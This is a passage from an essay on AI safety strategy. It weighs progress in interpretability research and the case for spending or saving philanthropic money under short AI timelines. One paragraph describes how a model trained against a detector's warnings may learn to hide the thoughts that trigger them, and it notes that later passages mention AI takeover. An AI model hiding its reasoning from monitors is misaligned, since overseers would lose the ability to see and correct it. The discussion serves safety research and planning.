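Gao thinks the field is progressing. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, roughly 250 times fewer. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

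Researchers can also measure these explanations by disabling everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still performs the task. Every existing technique currently scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers use less strict ones and gradually tighten them.

Gao's argument about debugging has grown stronger in one respect since 2025. DeepMind could solve the shutdown puzzle by reading Gemini's chain of thought, but that approach works less well on models that write down less of their reasoning. However, natural language autoencoders reveal some unwritten reasoning without a full account of how the model works.

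A commenter on Gao's essay added that partial tools may ultimately be less useful than full understanding. If a developer uses a detector's warnings to train a model, the model may learn to hide the thoughts that trigger them. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct that cause, and a full understanding might also be harder for the model to evade. Using the warnings only to decide which model to release would slow the shift toward hidden thoughts but not stop it.

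Another commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large AI system, because no person could hold all its detail in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the research ambitious if its real aim was to answer particular questions more reliably, but still wanted it to continue, partly because it was more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

The hardest objection to answer is that the work may take too long. Gao next hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, but gives no date for it. The commenter who warned about hidden thoughts also supported ambitious work, and defined a promising programme as one that could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. With a two-year median timeline, ten years of human work would almost certainly finish too late, so the case for ambitious work depends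 on AI doing much of it.

Ambitious interpretability may be easier to hand over to AI than most foundational research, because a computer can score a proposed circuit. Lindsey's team has made early progress with AI agents that locate parts of a model involved in alignment problems. But Gao concedes that none of the current measures is fully reliable. An AI that tried thousands of circuits might find one that scored well only because of a flaw in the measure before it found a true explanation. People who want AI to finish this programme should probably spend the next year or two improving the measures, which would also help them judge today's tools.

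### Did the practical tools need the earlier research?

Basic interpretability research missed its original aim, but if it made the new tools possible, the turn to near-term uses could still be an argument for funding such research. The evidence on whether it made them possible is mixed.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 took people who were used to altering a model's activations and knew what could go wrong, but it didn't take a dictionary of features. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a skill that interpretability researchers had built up. Natural language autoencoders don't need a dictionary either, since a copy of the model writes the descriptions. Like sparse autoencoders, they test a description of an activation by rebuilding the activation from it. Their designers also used older interpretability methods to check some of the findings. But a language model has to write well before it can describe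 its own activations, so more basic research in 2022 would probably not have produced this tool much sooner.

Basic work on reading activations continues alongside the practical projects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to a tool that shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. The original version averages measurements from many places in a text, some of which are mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, which helps both scientists and people building monitors.

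*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, gives further examples of basic findings that later proved useful. For example, the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that models use to continue patterns, led to better designs for another family of language models. This is good evidence that understanding models can have unexpected uses. For AI safety, the result is both good and bad, because better designs can also shorten timelines.

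Interpretability researchers adapted to near-term uses better than the field's original plan did. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, while Nanda came to think that its most ambitious vision was probably dead. Some of those researchers could move to audits and monitoring when companies needed them, so funding their training would have been valuable even though nobody had reverse-engineered a large model.

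That favours long programmes that train people in skills with other uses, but it doesn't justify how DeepMind's team ran its own. The team believes it would have progressed much faster in 2024 with proxy tasks, and that it learned little about its central hope in the first six months after the results that inspired the work. Earlier practical tests could have freed people for other work sooner without ending long-term research.

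A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that such tests drive out the most important science, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world even after developing them, let alone before. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Interpretability researchers can't settle this argument, because nobody will find out if a two-week limit ends work that would have led to a breakthrough in 2035.

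The evidence from Anthropic and DeepMind is also not fully independent. DeepMind's team drew on Lindsey's work when it explained its change of direction, both teams judged their own results, and both belong to companies that need working safety tools for their next models. The field as a whole didn't follow at once. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff were working on the practical approach.

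Interpretability researchers could also change course unusually easily, because they could apply their skills to models that companies were about to release and find out within weeks whether a method worked. People working on theories of agents have few such experiments available. If they waited as long as DeepMind did to test whether their work was useful, they might have much less to show for the time.

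## When to spend money and effort

A funder can pay for a useful project today, or invest the money and pay for a bigger one later. People face a similar choice with their time, but because they can't save hours, they have to invest them in activities that make later hours more productive, such as training or recruiting. Researchers were studying this choice long before forecasts shortened, and they initially assumed that there were probably decades to spare.

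### Two early arguments

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) that the further away a risk is, the harder it is to see what work will help. Someone who spent a decade making self-improving AI safer might find that the main danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools would have made it much easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done closer to the danger.

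Ord named four reasons to do some work early anyway. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. People who improve their skills early have more years to use them. Recruiters can bring in people who recruit others, so one early hour of work might produce a hundred later ones. Some research also has to go through many stages in order. Ord was least certain of this last reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

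He advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after that. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade he meant ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the balance should already have started shifting towards direct work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason not to wait that long. It was an early form of Delaney's neglectedness argument, that each person's work counts for more if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon", *S*) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later", *L*). The value of a little extra work on the first case, relative to the second, is

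[*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it before they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because he assumed each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

He collected between five and eight estimates of each ratio from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely. In a second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today keeps the total 1% higher from then on. Under that model, preparing for late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early arrival.

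The estimates varied so much that multiplying all the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying all the highest gives 153. But the probabilities have since shifted enough that both models now favour early arrival. With a 12-year median and a constant yearly chance, arrival within 20 years is 2.3 times as likely as arrival in the 50 years after that. If the other medians stay the same, the ratio in favour of early arrival is about 35 to 1 in the first model and about 7 to 1 in the second.

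### A model of the best spending rate

Neither paper told a funder how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that did. It imagines one funder in charge of all the money for AI safety, who can buy research or influence over AI developers and invests the rest. The funder tries to maximise

∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

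where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AI arrives at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that things go well given the preparations made by then, and *d* is a discount for other catastrophes. *Q* follows the same kind of S-shaped curve that Delaney mentions.

Their main inputs were:

- about $4 billion of capital, growing at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%
- steeply diminishing returns, so that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research or 15% more influence
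- influence that loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the developers a funder has influence over may fall behind
- a discount rate of 2% a year.

The paper cited Metaculus for timelines, where the median was then 2040, and also tried medians of 2030 and 2050. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year up to 2030. Ranges appear where the paper gives more than one figure.

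| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Actual spending was at most 3%. Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate at every level of difficulty, but most when safety is hard, because a funder with eight years can't save for decades until it is rich enough to reach the level where extra spending helps most. With a median timeline of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule scored 39% higher than spending a steady 4% a year.

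A funder gains more from correcting a forecast that is too long than from correcting one that is too short. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models a funder that is nearly certain of medium timelines, learns that they are short and changes its spending to match. The change raises the model's score by 40%, compared with 20% for a funder that expects short timelines and learns that they are medium.

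These figures are out of date. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth behind the capital estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it very odd that spending peaked after the most likely arrival date. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AI, so it leaves out the benefit that campaigners for a pause hope for.

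Two of Cook and Corlouer's less obvious results may still be useful. Lower investment growth reduced the best spending rate, presumably because a funder who expects to be rich later has less need to save, so high returns are not automatically a reason to wait. When they added a "fire alarm", a clear signal six months or a year before AI arrives, the funder did much better and also spent more before the alarm, so a funder can keep a reserve for the end and still spend faster now.

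### One grant, now or in three years

Suppose a funder has $1 million for work that takes a year to have an effect. It can grant the money now, or invest it and make a larger grant in three years. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, waiting multiplies the chance that the work takes effect in time by 2^(−3/*m*), where *m* is again the median in years. The table shows the value of waiting as a multiple of the value of a grant made now.

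| Investment return | Grant in three years | Median 2 years | Median 4 years | Median 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% a year | $1.28 million | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| 20% a year | $1.73 million | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Tenfold in three years | $10 million | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

Waiting is better when the yearly return is above 2^(1/*m*) − 1, where *m* is the median timeline in years. That threshold is 41% for a two-year median, 19% for a four-year median and 6% for a 12-year median. Ordinary shares might return more than 6% a year, but only an exceptional investment would return more than 41%.

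The table assumes that a dollar will do as much good in three years as it does today. If a grant's effect instead depends on its share of all the money given that year, and that total triples, every figure falls by two-thirds. At a 20% return, waiting then scores 0.48 even with a 12-year median. If the total grows tenfold, an investment that also grows tenfold only keeps the same share, and it scores 0.35 with a two-year median.

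It also leaves out what the early grant might lead to. An organisation founded with a grant in 2026 has three years to hire and learn before 2029, and a larger grant in 2029 can't make up for that time.

### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The main private funders of AI safety work are sharply increasing their giving. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $540 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

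| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these grants will last for years, so the work they fund will grow more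 slowly than the totals.

Coefficient Giving also approves grants faster now. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, received approval 12 days after the first conversation for an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

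In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates. The head of its AI safety grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. Coefficient Giving also says that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

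The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from early Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, hasn't grown in the same way. It plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. Its application rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, so an applicant could wait several months. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI, which fit the case for slowing development first. He is also helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process but plans four rounds a year. In its first round, recommendations were due two months after the application deadline.

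Some funders have few staff for the amount of money they give away. In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised to give away $1 billion over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The bulletin estimates that a quarter of the foundation's 2026 giving will go to AI safety and related work, with two staff to handle it. That would be $125 million per staff member, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving.

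Public money is unlikely to fill gaps this quickly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy because government won't move as fast (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). AISI is a partial exception, but a government programme often has to wait for a budget before it can take applications.

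### Money from AI company shares

A far larger sum may become available. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company has also pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, about $75 billion at the same valuation.

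Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held roughly $370 billion in charitable assets. Paying out 10% of this each year would produce about $37 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. But Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate the same assets would yield $3.7–5.6 billion a year, and much of it could go to global health or animal welfare rather than AI safety.

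The founders' pledge is also "voluntary, revocable" (quoted in Canelakes, 2026), and its value depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, so the new donors may be choosing their first large grants just as the earliest deadlines pass.

Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of the effective altruism movement's money would go to AI safety. If 15% of Ransohoff's $370 billion also went to AI safety, the field would have about $55 billion, and this year's spending of $1.8 billion would be roughly 3% of that. By this measure, funders are spending no faster than in 2022, when the model's results suggested that 3% was too low. The comparison is a little unfair because today's funders don't control the new donors' money, but it gives people with money available now a reason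 to use it first.

Small donors had reached this conclusion before the share offering. In the post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, one donor wished they had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and planned to give more in 2025 for the same reason. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late, and that nobody else may be ready in time.

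### Are there enough people to use the money?

Money can't do much if nobody good is available to spend it, or if nobody has time to approve grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, is mostly about the shortage of people to approve grants. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied.

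One commenter found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also said the Survival and Flourishing Fund temporarily hires people with community experience, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works.

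The reply was that an organisation may want money from other funders for the sake of independence, may be waiting in a queue, or may have uses for the money that are good but not good enough to fund. Coefficient Giving's staff also spend much of their time finding founders for new organisations, which takes longer than judging applications. It can hire graduates, but only as many as its experienced managers can supervise.

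Five gifts of $10 million would be quick to make, but they come to only 5% of Coefficient Giving's budget for the year. Spending more would require new organisations or much bigger plans from existing ones. Coefficient Giving has encouraged bigger plans, with more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Organisations can also spend more on computing without hiring anyone. Higher salaries can attract people from AI companies, but if they only move researchers between safety groups, the field pays more for the same work.

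With a two-year median, a grant loses 29% of its value if it is delayed by a year. A project 71% as good as the one a funder hopes to find next year is therefore an equally good choice today. If the money would have earned 20% in the meantime, that threshold rises to 85%. With a 12-year median and no investment return, it is 94%. A funder with short timelines should therefore accept weaker projects, though not harmful ones. Another commenter on the recruitment post cited Coefficient Giving's earlier grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight.

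Delaying donations until your judgement improves can also fail, because people learn by giving. In the comments on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one donor regretted putting money into an account that can fund only registered charities, because the best opportunities turned out not to be registered charities. Another commenter replied that the donor might have learned this sooner by trying to make a donation the year before.

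### Saving money to buy AI labour

The hiring problem might disappear if AI could do the work. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until the intelligence explosion. They think AI investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the money put in. During the explosion, donors could pay for AI to do research on biological defence, computer security, interpretability or neglected parts of philosophy. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains.

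On this view, donors don't have to spend their money before AI matches people. That removes the main disadvantage of waiting in the worked example, so money that grows tenfold is worth ten times as much. MacAskill and Davidson think the argument is much weaker for small donors, who are presumably less likely to run out of good things to fund today.

In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. In August, Manifund, a platform that makes quick grants to AI safety and other projects, replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the figure should be 30–50%.

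Its first reason for giving now is the crowding effect. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion and plan to give already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits and the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, it might be 1% of total funding of a trillion dollars a year. The figures are deliberately extreme, but the same problem arises with any return that other donors also earn.

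Manifund also objects that by the time AI can replace human workers completely, people may have lost much of their influence. Paying such an AI billions of dollars to solve alignment raises the same problem of trust as any handover of research to AI. Organisations also take years to find out what works and to earn trust, and more money later cannot make up for those years. MacAskill shares part of this worry. He says the whole argument might fail if large-scale giving depends on learning from real events one after another, because AI labour cannot speed that up.

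The later window may also be brief. Suppose a donor needs six months to arrange contracts, instruct AI researchers and check the first results. If the window closes at a constant rate with a median of one year, the donor has a 71% chance of finishing before it closes. If the median is three months, the chance is 25%. Even then, a tenfold investment return would make waiting worth 2.5 times as much as a grant today, so a short window alone doesn't rule out waiting. But if other donors' money also rises tenfold, waiting is worth only 0.25 times as much as a grant today.

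Price and access could reduce this further. A donor would have to compete for computing power with AI companies that could earn far more by using it to improve their own models, and might not sell their best models at all. AI can already do a lot of research whose answers can be checked, so a donor can buy some of this labour now and learn where it fails.

Mowshowitz, quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, says that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible. A commenter on another copy of the same post attributed part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could still turn out far better or far worse, so he cares relatively more about improving it than about survival. A donor who agrees may do more good by saving money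 for when people make decisions about that future, but one who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has to act before it can happen.

The two sides agree about some spending. MacAskill thinks the best use of money today is often whatever will help a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. That could mean paying a team to test AI researchers on real safety problems, negotiating access to computing power, or building tools to check the results. Some protection against other disasters also needs an early start because it involves slow physical work. One commenter mentioned pilot factories and experiments on growing crops under simulated nuclear winter, which no amount of AI labour could complete in a few weeks.

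A donor who keeps a reserve needs to make sure it gets used. The donor's values may drift over a long wait, so the podcast discusses handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. The foundation would also need a rule for when to start spending. If it waits for public agreement that an intelligence explosion has begun, it could release the money after most of the window has passed. A better trigger would be something outsiders can measure early, such as METR finding that progress at a leading company has doubled again.
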